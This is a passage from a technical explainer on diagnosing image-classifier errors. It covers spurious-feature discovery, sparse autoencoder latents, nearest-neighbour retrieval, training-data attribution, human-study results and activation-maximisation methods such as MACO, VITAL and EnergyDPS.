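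In the class "hummingbird", the training images that activate the second component most show red bird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the training set and found a feeder visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs. Another 15% showed part of a feeder, which the third component detected.

Neural PCA was compared with the method behind an earlier dataset, Salient ImageNet. That method ranks single units by their average weighted activation on a class and selects the top five for inspection. On the same robust network, the top five units for "hummingbird" all had similar top images, and none revealed the feeder, probably because a high average favours features common to most of the class. Neural PCA is based on variation instead, and because its components are at right angles, they tend to show different groups of photographs.

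Roughly 70% of the hummingbird training photographs show no feeder, so a missed hummingbird photograph without one is normal for the class. The missing feeder might contribute to an error in a difficult case, but it can't be enough to cause one by itself if the network recognises most of the training photographs without feeders.

A network with 2,048 penultimate units has 2,048 components per class, far too many to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the most variation, synthesised an image for each, and selected the ten whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A researcher then saw, for each component, the synthesised image, the five training images of the class with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if it met three conditions:

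- The synthesised image mainly showed an object that doesn't belong to the class.
- All five training images showed that object.
- The heatmaps were brightest away from the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed those the two disagreed about, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

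If you start from a particular misclassified photograph, it makes more sense to inspect the components that lower its logit the most, even if the model assigns low confidence to their synthesised images.

### Patches and latents in vision transformers

Since 2025, much of the work on vision transformers has used sparse autoencoder latents instead of single units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the largest manual survey, covering about 6,600 latents from every layer of three transformers, including CLIP. The researchers and 16 non-experts rated latents easier to interpret than raw units in all layers. Early layers mostly contained latents for colours and lines, and late layers had more for objects. Latents in the middle layers were harder to interpret, and some responded to things like the space between two objects. The late layers are therefore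 the natural place to start looking for a missing object or companion.

The survey also showed people the most active patches alongside the most active images. An early latent may be active on only one small patch of a photograph, so the whole photograph gives little idea of what that patch contains. One latent responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies neatly within a patch. Its top patches would all show the same corner, even though the full photographs would look unrelated. For later latents, the survey added the class labels of the top images and the classes that each latent's direction would favour at the output.

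In late layers, however, the most active patch may not contain what activated the latent. A transformer passes information between patches in every layer, so something in one part of the photograph can activate a latent in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found a CLIP latent they named "Despair" that activated most strongly on a patch of bare floor because of spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph. They inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and found very few such cases before layer 9, but about 14% in layer 22.

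To fix this, they compute an attribution map for the latent itself, tracing its activation back to the input patches. They tested the map by starting with a blank image and adding the patches in order of importance. The latent's activation recovered faster in this order than when they ranked the patches by activation. Each latent's map requires an extra backward pass through the network, so you would probably use it only for the few latents with the largest shortfalls.

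Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a more confusing case in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They decomposed the activations of DINOv2, another vision transformer, into 32,000 latents and found that classification relied partly on "Elsewhere" latents, which are active everywhere except on the object. Gu and colleagues report that such a latent can be essential for indicating that the object is present. The top patches for a "cow" latent of this kind might all show grass. If the latent were inactive on a photograph of a cow on a beach, you might blame the missing grass when the network had failed to detect the cow.

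Fel and colleagues rank latents by their average activation times their weight for a class. You can measure a shortfall instead by replacing the average activation with the average minus the activation on the failed photograph, as with units. But the latents reconstruct the original activations only approximately. In this case they captured a little over 88% of the variation, so they could miss part of a shortfall. Fel and colleagues also warn that ordinary sparse autoencoders find different latents each time they are trained. They used a version that keeps each direction within the range of real activations, which makes the results more repeatable. With an ordinary autoencoder, it is worth training a second one to see whether the suspected feature turns up again.

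## Looking at the training images nearest to the misclassified one

A search for the training images nearest to the misclassified photograph uses all the penultimate-layer activations at once, so you don't have to guess which unit matters. Ranking the training set by a unit's activation requires you to choose the unit first.

The drawback is that near neighbours mostly have and lack the same features as the photograph. If a purse barely activates the buckle unit, its nearest neighbours will tend to barely activate it too, and you can't tell from a row of bags without buckles that a buckle would have helped. You can only see the missing feature by comparing the photograph with images that the network classifies correctly.

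The table compares the invented purse, which the network classified as a backpack, with three invented training images. It uses the same class weights as before.

| Image | Buckle | Handle | Leather | Padded strap | Distance from failed image | Margin, "purse" over "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed purse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Backpack | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
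| Purse with a small clasp | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Purse with a large buckle | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The backpack is closest. The purse with the small clasp is the nearest purse that the network gets right, but the clasp is easy to overlook. The purse with the large buckle makes the missing feature obvious because the buckle is its only difference from the failed image, but this purse is more than four times as far away. Looking some way down the ranking is therefore worthwhile.

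The shortfall calculation also works with a single neighbour in place of the class average. The purse with the clasp has a margin 0.8 higher than the failed purse. The buckle unit accounts for 0.4 of this difference, the strap for 0.3 and the handle for 0.1. Unlike an average, a neighbour is a photograph you can look at. It often resembles the failed one in pose and background, which leaves fewer differences to consider.

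### Which images to search

The nearest images from the predicted class show what the network mistook the photograph for. Here they would be backpacks, probably with padded straps, so they help identify extra features in the photograph that suggested the wrong class. They may also reveal bad training labels, for example if several of the "backpacks" are really purses. But they can't show which features of a purse the photograph lacks.

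To find what the misclassified image lacks, you need the nearest training images from its true class that the network classifies correctly. Networks misclassify many of their own training images, as Singla and colleagues found with purses, and some of these could be among the nearest neighbours of a misclassified purse. The misclassified neighbours are still useful as a separate group. If the correctly classified purses have a clasp, but the original purse and its misclassified neighbours don't, the clasp is a better candidate for the missing feature than if you had looked at the correctly classified purses alone.

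A third option is to take one neighbour from each of the classes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities. This shows several alternatives at once, which helps when the classes look alike, as species of tern do. But with only one image per class, you can't tell what the correctly classified images of the true class have in common.

### Measuring similarity

The simplest measures compare the penultimate activations of two images, x and x′. One is the distance used in the table,

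d(x, x′) = √( Σ_j (φ_j(x) − φ_j(x′))² )

and another is the cosine similarity,

cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) = Σ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

where ‖φ(x)‖ is the length of the list of activations treated as a vector. Cosine ignores this length, so two images with the same proportions of activation count as identical even if one activates every unit twice as strongly. That could hide missing evidence when all the activations are weak.

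Neither measure uses the class weights, so a difference in an irrelevant unit counts as much as an equal difference in the buckle unit. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an idea of how much this can matter in *PCNN*. They re-ranked the most probable species from a ResNet-50, which identified 200 bird species with 85.8% accuracy, by the cosine similarity between the photograph and the nearest training image of each species. Accuracy fell to 60.2%. Comparing each photograph with its 20 nearest training images gave 85.5%, so a single neighbour per class seems to be an unreliable sample.

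Other measures use gradients. During training, the *loss* measures how badly the network does on an image x with label y. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the label. The gradient g(x, y) lists how the loss would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. If two images have gradients in the same direction, training on one should also reduce the loss on the other. *Gradient cosine* measures this agreement:

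cos(g(x, y), g(x′, y′))

An *influence function* estimates how much the loss on x would rise if you removed x′ from the training set and retrained:

g(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x′, y′)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how the weights would readjust.

For a linear classifier with inputs x and x′, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, show that gradient cosine splits into two factors:

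cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. The first factor compares the errors in the predictions, and the second compares the inputs. The errors depend on the label, so the result depends on which label you give the failed image.

Suppose "purse" and "backpack" are the only classes. With a margin of −0.2, the failed purse has probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.55. If you label it "backpack", as the network did, r is (0.45, −0.45). If you label it "purse", r is (−0.55, 0.55). A training purse with a probability of 0.9 for "purse" has r′ = (−0.1, 0.1), so the first factor is −1 with the predicted label and +1 with the true one. The label therefore determines which training images the search draws from, and finding purses requires the true label.

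### How the measures performed in tests

Hanawa and colleagues tested these measures on small networks and linear classifiers for images, text and tables. One test compared the rankings from a trained network with those from a network with random weights. If the two were similar, the measure was ignoring what the network had learned. Another test checked whether the most similar training example belonged to the class that the network had predicted. For the last test, they randomly merged the original classes into two, trained networks on the merged classes, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class as the test input. For example, a cat should be matched with another cat rather than a frog.

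Distance and cosine in the last hidden layer passed the random-weights test, as did all the gradient measures. The average success rates on the other two were:

| Measure | Nearest example has the predicted class | Nearest example has the same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, last hidden layer | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
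| Influence function, with gradient lengths cancelled | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradient cosine | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions did badly because a few training examples had extremely long gradients, and these ranked highest for many different test images, whatever their class. Gradient cosine removes the effect of length, and Hanawa and colleagues recommended it based on these results.

This recommendation is less well supported for debugging. When the network makes an error, a measure scores well on the test with the predicted class by finding more images of the wrong class. Gradient cosine also has an advantage in that test because it uses the label directly. The test with merged classes is harder to pass by using the label, but it included only correct predictions. Both tests check whether a user would find the retrieved example convincing, not whether the example contributed to the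 network's answer.

### Which training images influenced the answer

Newer research on *training-data attribution* concentrates on that second matter. An attribution method gives each training image i a score τ_i for its effect on the output for one photograph. You could test a score by removing the image and retraining, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the thousands of runs this takes are prohibitively expensive. Researchers usually retrain on random subsets S_1, S_2, … of the training set instead, and calculate the *linear datamodeling score*:

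LDS = rank correlation of F(S_m) with Σ_{i in S_m} τ_i

F(S_m) is the output for the photograph, such as its margin, averaged over networks trained on subset S_m. An LDS of 1 means that adding up the attribution scores in each subset ranks the subsets in the same order as F(S_m).

Even this takes a lot of computation, because training is so noisy. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) used 12,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, 40 on each of 300 random halves of the training set. For a typical test image, repeating the training on the same half produced 3.43 times as much variance in the margin as switching to another half did. By estimating this noise and correcting for it, they matched the accuracy of the usual five runs per subset with two to five times fewer retrainings.

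The noise also matters for a single misclassified photograph. Another network trained on the same images might have classified it correctly, so a training image that seems responsible may have had little to do with the error. Researchers often average attribution scores over several networks to reduce noise, but the averages describe a typical network trained that way, and the one you are debugging may not be typical.

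Methods also disagree because they measure different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices: which output to explain, how to change the training data, and how to update the network afterwards. Even exact calculations can rank the training images differently if these choices differ.

Their framework also shows what plain similarity leaves out. Suppose you adjust the last-layer weights w of one score slightly to raise that score for the training image x′, so that w becomes w + ηφ(x′), where η is a small number. The score of the failed image x then changes by

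η Σ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′)

This is the step size times the similarity of the two images (not divided by their lengths). It doesn't depend on the label of x′, so mislabelling a training image doesn't change its score.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the consequence by mislabelling 20% of CIFAR-10's training images and trying to find them with different methods. Each ranked the images by how much they seemed to harm predictions on a trusted set.

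| Method | Output to explain | Share with wrong labels among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 20% |
| Similarity of representations | None | 22% |
| TracIn, which adds up gradient products over the course of training | Loss | 54% |
| TracIn | Logit of the correct class | 83% |
| LiSSA, an approximate influence function | Loss | 65% |
| LiSSA | Logit of the correct class | 49% |
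| LiSSA | Margin | 78% |

Influence functions had been among the worst measures in Hanawa and colleagues' tests, but an approximate version did well here because the task was different. The best output to explain depended on the method, so the margin isn't necessarily the right one, even though it determines whether the answer is wrong.

Other recent results further weaken the earlier tests. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that TRAK, another attribution method, gave informative scores even on networks with random weights, so a measure that gives similar rankings with and without training may still be useful. The LDS also adds up the scores of individual images, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this can miss joint effects. For example, if either of two groups of photographs is enough to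 teach the network a feature, removing one group has no effect, but removing both does.

Attribution can only score images that are in the training set. If the network relies on buckles because the set contains too few purses without them, attribution cannot score the most important images, because nobody collected them. It is worth the effort if you suspect that bad labels caused the error. Distance in the penultimate layer is a reasonable default for finding what the failed photograph lacks, because it compares the same activations that determine the margin.

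### How neighbours affect people's judgement

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether seeing the nearest training images helps people to recognise a network's errors. They asked 320 people without special training whether a ResNet-34's answers were right, using either ImageNet photographs or photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Each person answered 30 scored questions.

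People who saw the neighbours were right 76.1% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence score. The study reports a statistically significant advantage there over two kinds of heatmap, but not over confidence scores alone. On dogs, people who saw the neighbours did worse than those who saw only the confidence score, at 57.2% compared with 61.7%, and this difference was statistically significant.

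Before each question, everyone had also seen three randomly chosen training images of the predicted class. So the harm on dogs probably came from seeing examples chosen for their resemblance to the photograph, rather than from seeing examples at all. When the network confuses two similar breeds, the nearest training images of the wrong breed may look just like the dog in the photograph.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested whether a different pool of images would help. They showed 60 people bird photographs, each with a predicted species and five other images. For 33 participants, all five images were from the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one image from each of the five most probable species. Half of the predictions were wrong. The table gives the results of both studies, excluding photographs from the 2021 study that were altered to fool the network.

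| Photographs | What people saw | Correct when the network was right | Correct when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet | Three neighbours, predicted class | 89.3% | 63.3% |
| Dogs | Confidence only | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Dogs | Three neighbours, predicted class | 79.6% | 33.0% |
| Birds | Five neighbours, predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% |
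| Birds | One neighbour from each of five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% |

Showing people neighbours from several classes raised their overall accuracy in judging the classifier's answers on birds from 54.6% to 64.6%. They became more sceptical in general, rejecting 20% of right answers, up from 9%. But their rejections of wrong answers rose much more, from 22% to 49%, so although they still accepted about half of the errors, they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

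Which display looks best overall depends on how common errors are. The bird classifier was 88.6% accurate on the full test set. If people behaved the same way on that set, those shown neighbours from the predicted species would be right about 83% of the time and those shown several species about 76%, because accepting everything is a good strategy when errors are rare. Neighbours also gave the highest accuracy on dogs, 82.9%, when Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen reweighted their results to match the normal frequency of errors. When you are debugging, you already know the answer is wrong, so the last column of the table matters most.

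### How neighbours can excuse an error

Looking at neighbours can also make a known error seem more acceptable. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with 349 people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They paired the classifier with a "twin", a nearest-neighbour search that weights features as the classifier does. When the classifier read a 6 as a 0, for example, the twin retrieved training images labelled 0 that looked like a 6. People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each classification was correct. A comparison group saw three unrelated digits instead of neighbours.

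In the first experiment, the average rating for wrong classifications was 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without. In the second, it was 1.40 with neighbours and 1.24 without. Ratings for correct classifications hardly changed, and neighbours had no significant effect on trust in the system. The effect on ratings of errors is small, and people still clearly thought the answers were wrong. But everyone could read these digits, and you might be more easily persuaded when the classes are unfamiliar.

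In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed the nearest training images to 96 English speakers, who judged classifications of ordinary digits and of digits from Kannada, an Indian script. People found it harder to tell right classifications from wrong ones in Kannada, and took longer. This shows that seeing the nearest images doesn't make up for a lack of expertise, but because everyone saw them, we can't tell whether they made matters worse.

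*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) suggests that neighbours can change how people see the picture itself. The researchers asked 149 people to say whether photographs showed baseball and to predict what a classifier would answer. Some participants also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours from either class. The researchers had chosen photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. In the last round of 20 photographs, participants who saw neighbours predicted the classifier's answer correctly 14.3 times on average, and the others 12.8 times. This is a modest success, because always assuming that the classifier was right would have scored 14.

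This group's own accuracy in identifying the photographs fell from 98.9% before they saw any neighbours to 92.4% and 93.4% in the two rounds with neighbours. The comparison group stayed at about 98%. Seeing neighbours may therefore help you understand the network's answer while drawing your own answer towards it.

For the purse, a row of similar-looking backpacks would look just as convincing whether the photograph was ambiguous or the network depended far too heavily on buckles. The photograph might well be ambiguous. In the 2021 study, about 63% of the medium-difficulty ImageNet photographs that people misjudged when shown nearest neighbours had debatable labels. But if you stopped at that explanation, you could miss a problem with the network.

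### Choosing a safer display

Of the displays tested in these experiments, the one showing a neighbour from each of several probable classes has the best evidence that it helps people notice errors. That evidence comes from one study, in which people judged whether the labels on bird images were right. No one in these experiments had to say what a photograph lacked, and no one saw a separate row of the nearest correctly classified images from the true class. That row is the logical place to look for missing evidence, but whether it helps people is untested.

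Some precautions follow from the results, though they are also untested as a procedure. One is to decide what the photograph shows before looking at any neighbours, since they may change your mind. Another is to put correctly classified images of the true class next to images of the predicted class, so that you don't see only the resemblance to the wrong class. A third is to print the activations of the units with the largest shortfalls under each image, which in the purse example would draw attention to the small clasp.

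You can also add images that are very different from the misclassified one. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, describe a system for medical scans that can retrieve both the most similar and the most dissimilar labelled cases. They measured its accuracy automatically, without a study of doctors. The most dissimilar cases are probably less useful for finding missing evidence, because they differ from the misclassified image in too many ways. A purse further down the ranking that differs mainly in its buckle makes a better comparison and suggests what to add when you test the feature by changing the photograph.

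## Synthesising an image of what a unit or class responds to

In the invented example, one purse differed from the misclassified one only in its buckle. Real photographs of two purses rarely differ in only one feature, because the leather, lighting and background also vary. Activation maximisation doesn't require finding such a pair, because it generates an image that strongly activates the unit. If the image for the unit with the largest shortfall shows buckles but no bags, the unit probably responds to the buckles themselves.

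### The algorithm

You have to choose a target, a starting image, a constraint, a step rule and a stopping point.

The target is a number a(x) that the network computes from the image x. In the penultimate layer, the usual targets are all weighted sums of activations:

a(x) = Σ_j v_j φ_j(x)

For a single unit, v_j is 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. For the logit of class k, v_j is the class weight w_kj. For the margin of k over a rival p, v_j is w_kj − w_pj. Other combinations of units use other weights.

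For a purse that the network called a backpack, the margin (the "purse" logit minus the "backpack" logit) is more relevant than the "purse" logit alone, because it leaves out features that raise both logits equally. But the margin also rises when the "backpack" logit falls, so the synthesised image may contain things that only count against backpacks. *Feature Visualization* gives a similar reason for preferring logits to probabilities: the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

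With a constraint, the search is for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Nobody can check every possible image, so the program starts with one and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∂[a(x) − λR(x)]/∂x

The last term uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed, and η sets the step size. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. It usually stops after a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 and reported that further steps still seemed to bring slow improvement, so in practice x* is the image the search had reached when it stopped.

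### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

Without a penalty, the search can raise the target by combining many tiny changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1 and the target's gradient with respect to it is 0.01 or −0.01, changing every number by 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the target by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, as long as the gradient stays the same. That could be more than a real object would add, even though no single change is visible.

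Adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer, exploit the same weakness. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, because these leave chequerboard patterns in the gradient. It adds that the cause isn't fully understood.

### The earlier remedies

One early remedy was to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, using the *total variation*

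R(x) = Σ |x_(r,c+1) − x_(r,c)| + |x_(r+1,c) − x_(r,c)|

where r and c are the row and column. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Both suppress noise, but they also suppress real edges, and a buckle consists largely of edges.

Another was to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. The target then becomes the average of a(τ(x)) over the random transformations τ. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions no longer activates the unit reliably, while an object still does after moving slightly. *Feature Visualization* shifted images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%. These transformations also make it harder to produce features that depend on exact position or fine detail.

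The third remedy was to work in frequency space. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the frame to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, with a scaling that favours the slow ones. Noise can still build up if the gradient consistently points towards it.

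Optimising an image in frequency space while applying random transformations became the standard method, but it worked badly on deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to synthesise images for every ImageNet class of a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy in high frequencies than photographs do, a difference the researchers had not seen with older networks.

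### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

Their solution, MACO, sets the magnitude r of every wave to its average over ImageNet and searches only for the phases θ:

θ* = argmax E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iθ))))]

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and E_τ is the average over random transformations. MACO changes only the phase, on the reasoning that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Because the magnitudes are fixed, high-frequency noise can't accumulate and there is no λ to tune. The only transformations are added noise and random crops covering about a quarter of the image on average.

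Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures contained recognisable features by showing them to six other classifiers. These assigned 82% to 97% of the pictures from a ResNetV2 to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. For a vision transformer, the range was 48% to 84%, compared with 25% to 62% for the older method.

An online experiment with 174 people also compared MACO's pictures of what a unit responds to with the older kind. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. People who had seen MACO's pictures did significantly better than those who had seen the older kind. The older pictures gave no significant advantage over having none.

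Making the pictures more readable lowered the activation. On another vision transformer, removing the crops and noise from MACO raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures look less like photographs. The logit of a synthesised image therefore may not be the highest the network can produce.

The fixed magnitudes also limit what can appear in the image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require frequencies unlike those of natural images. For instance, if a network relied on a fine, regular pattern left by one camera, MACO would have limited ability to reproduce it.

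### VITAL: matching photographs instead of maximising

Maximising tends to fill the frame with copies. If one buckle raises a channel's average activation, twenty buckles raise it more. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces the maximum with a match to real photographs:

1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training images of that class. For an inner unit, they are the small patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
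2. In several layers, sort each channel's activations over all positions from lowest to highest. Average the sorted lists over the reference images.
3. Start from a random image, sort its activations in the same way, and change the pixels to reduce the average squared difference between the two lists. Small penalties on pixel values and on variation between neighbours remove leftover noise.

Suppose a channel has four positions and the reference list is 0, 0, 1, 3. An image crowded with buckles might give 2, 2, 3, 3. Its total activation is higher, but it would match the reference less well than an image with one buckle. The differences are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so its penalty is (4 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.

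Görgün and colleagues used several methods to make images for the ImageNet classes, then classified the images with CLIP. The table shows how often CLIP assigned the intended class.

| Network | Real photographs | Older frequency-space method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.6% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% |
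| ViT-L/16 | 64.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L/32 | 65.8% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% |

The last two networks are vision transformers. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of real images, reached 29.9% on ResNet-50 and 10.0% on DenseNet-121.

These figures are much worse for MACO than those in the paper that introduced it. ResNet-50 recognised only 29% of the pictures that MACO made from it, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so results seem to depend heavily on the settings, and researchers may not find the best settings for a rival method.

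People also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand. In a study with 58 participants, some questions asked for a short description of an unlabelled picture. Descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the class name than those of MACO's or DeepInversion's. A second study, with 42 participants, used a covered-photograph test like the one for MACO. For inner units, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the older method. That comparison covered only nine units.

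Because VITAL imitates reference photographs, its pictures may include features that purses usually have but the network hardly uses. This makes them an imperfect guide to the evidence a misclassified image lacks. A high CLIP score doesn't rule out the problem, since a random photograph of a real purse would score about as well and reveal nothing about the network. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter by adding 20 images from other classes to them. The share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, although the network they came from still recognised 99.9%.

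A partial remedy is to multiply each activation by its relevance to the target before matching. An attribution method computes the relevance scores by tracing the target's activation back through the network. For a unit that responds to animals' ears, this removes activations caused by the background in the same photographs. VITAL uses the weighting for inner units but omits it for classes by default, because people find whole objects easier to recognise.

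For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the default picture shows the whole mushroom, but the weighted one shows little beyond the cap and the colour of the spores. If you were investigating a missed agaric with its stem hidden, the default picture might lead you to blame the error on the hidden stem. The weighted picture is the better choice here, though it is harder to read.

Sorting also discards the position of each activation, so VITAL can produce the right parts in the wrong arrangement. It produces poor pictures of ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and for one vision transformer its pictures of scorpions and water snakes don't clearly show the animal. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a picture for a class and two to three minutes to make one for an inner unit. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds for a class.

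### Generators and the KL-minimal method

You can make a picture look natural by generating it with a second network. This *generator* G turns a list of numbers z into an image that looks roughly like a photograph, and the program searches for the z that maximises the activation a(G(z)). It is hard to tell which details raised the activation and which the generator added because they usually appear alongside the others. A generator trained on ordinary photographs might put a buckle on a purse because most purses like it in those photographs have one.

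*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to maximising. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, the image with the highest score can be unlike nearly all the images that activate a unit.

They look for a whole distribution of images instead. Let p be the distribution of natural images, s(x) the activation, and m the average activation you want. They choose the distribution q that minimises the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

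KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

while keeping the average of s(x) under q at m or above. The divergence measures how far q departs from p. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z

where β grows with m and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an invented example, 90% of bags have no fastener, 9% have a small clasp and 1% have a large buckle, with activations of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 2, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Large buckles come to dominate, but some clasps remain, whereas a search for the maximum would show only the buckle.

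In practice, p comes from a *diffusion model*, a generator that starts with noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the new method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, measures the activation on that estimate, and shifts the noisy image in the direction that would raise the activation. This only approximates q, because the exact correction is too hard to compute.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 sparse autoencoder latents from a convolutional version of DINOv3. They compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through a learned text prompt. They adjusted all three methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two language models rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly the pictures shared a concept. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of image quality. Higher is better for every score.

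| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Average of four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater scored EnergyDPS highest, though one put it only slightly above MACO (2.90 against 2.77) and another put it far above (3.57 against 1.02). The comparison leaves out VITAL, and the tests cover latents rather than class logits. The method works with any score that has a gradient, so you could use it with a margin, but we don't know how well that would work. One image took 96 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, twice as long as with MACO.

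Two of their other experiments show how much an outside influence can add to the pictures. In one, they swapped the diffusion model for one trained only on faces. Both quality scores fell but stayed above MACO's, so a high score for image quality doesn't show that the prior suits the feature. In the other, they kept a latent's activation at roughly 16 to 18 while pulling the pictures towards a text prompt about a great white shark. The content changed greatly as the pull grew, so very different pictures can evidently activate the same latent about equally, and what you see depends partly on what else guided the search.

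A suspicious detail in an EnergyDPS picture is a good reason to make another picture with MACO, which has no generator. If the detail appears in both, it is less likely to come from the diffusion model. If it appears only with EnergyDPS, it could come from the diffusion model's prior, or MACO might be unable to produce it.

### Where the search starts

The methods above usually start from random noise, though plain grey also works. Nothing in the starting image suggests an object, so the content comes from the network and whatever constraint or prior you use. The dumbbells with arms came from this kind of start. The resulting picture shows what raises the target in general, not specifically what a particular photograph lacks. A "purse" picture might show a handle, leather and a buckle when the failed photograph already has the handle and leather.

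Starting from the failed photograph x₀ is more specific. You can maximise the margin while penalising squared distance from x₀, then look at what the search added. With an ordinary network, however, the easiest addition is usually noise. Zhu and Cangelosi began with correctly classified photographs and raised the logit of another class for 30 steps, allowing each pixel to change by at most 1% of its range for a ResNet and 5% for a vision transformer. The network classified an altered photograph of a ladybird as a "monarch butterfly", although it looked almost the same to a person. They set the limits to keep the change invisible, but loosening them alone would probably just allow stronger noise.

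This kind of search is more useful on a robust model. Small changes to the image have little effect on such a model, so the search has to make larger ones, and these more often look like parts of objects, as with Singla and colleagues' monkeys, although those photographs already activated the unit strongly. The robust model may not use the same features as the network that failed, so you would at least need to check that it misclassifies the same photograph, and even then it may do so for another reason.

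A search that starts from the failed photograph can also stall. In a ResNet-50, each channel passes through a ReLU just before the network averages it. If the buckle channel is zero everywhere on the photograph, small changes to the pixels usually leave it at zero. Its gradient is then zero, so the search has no direction in which to change the pixels. This is more likely the more completely a feature is missing. You can avoid the problem by using the channel's values before the ReLU as the target, or by starting from noise and comparing the result with the photograph.

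### One picture shows one facet

A class usually has several typical appearances, or *facets*. The purse class might include leather bags with buckles and beaded evening bags with clasps. If the search reaches a purse logit of 12 with a buckle and could have reached 11 with beads, the resulting image shows only the buckle. You might then conclude that the network expects buckles on all purses, when it would also have recognised a beaded bag without one.

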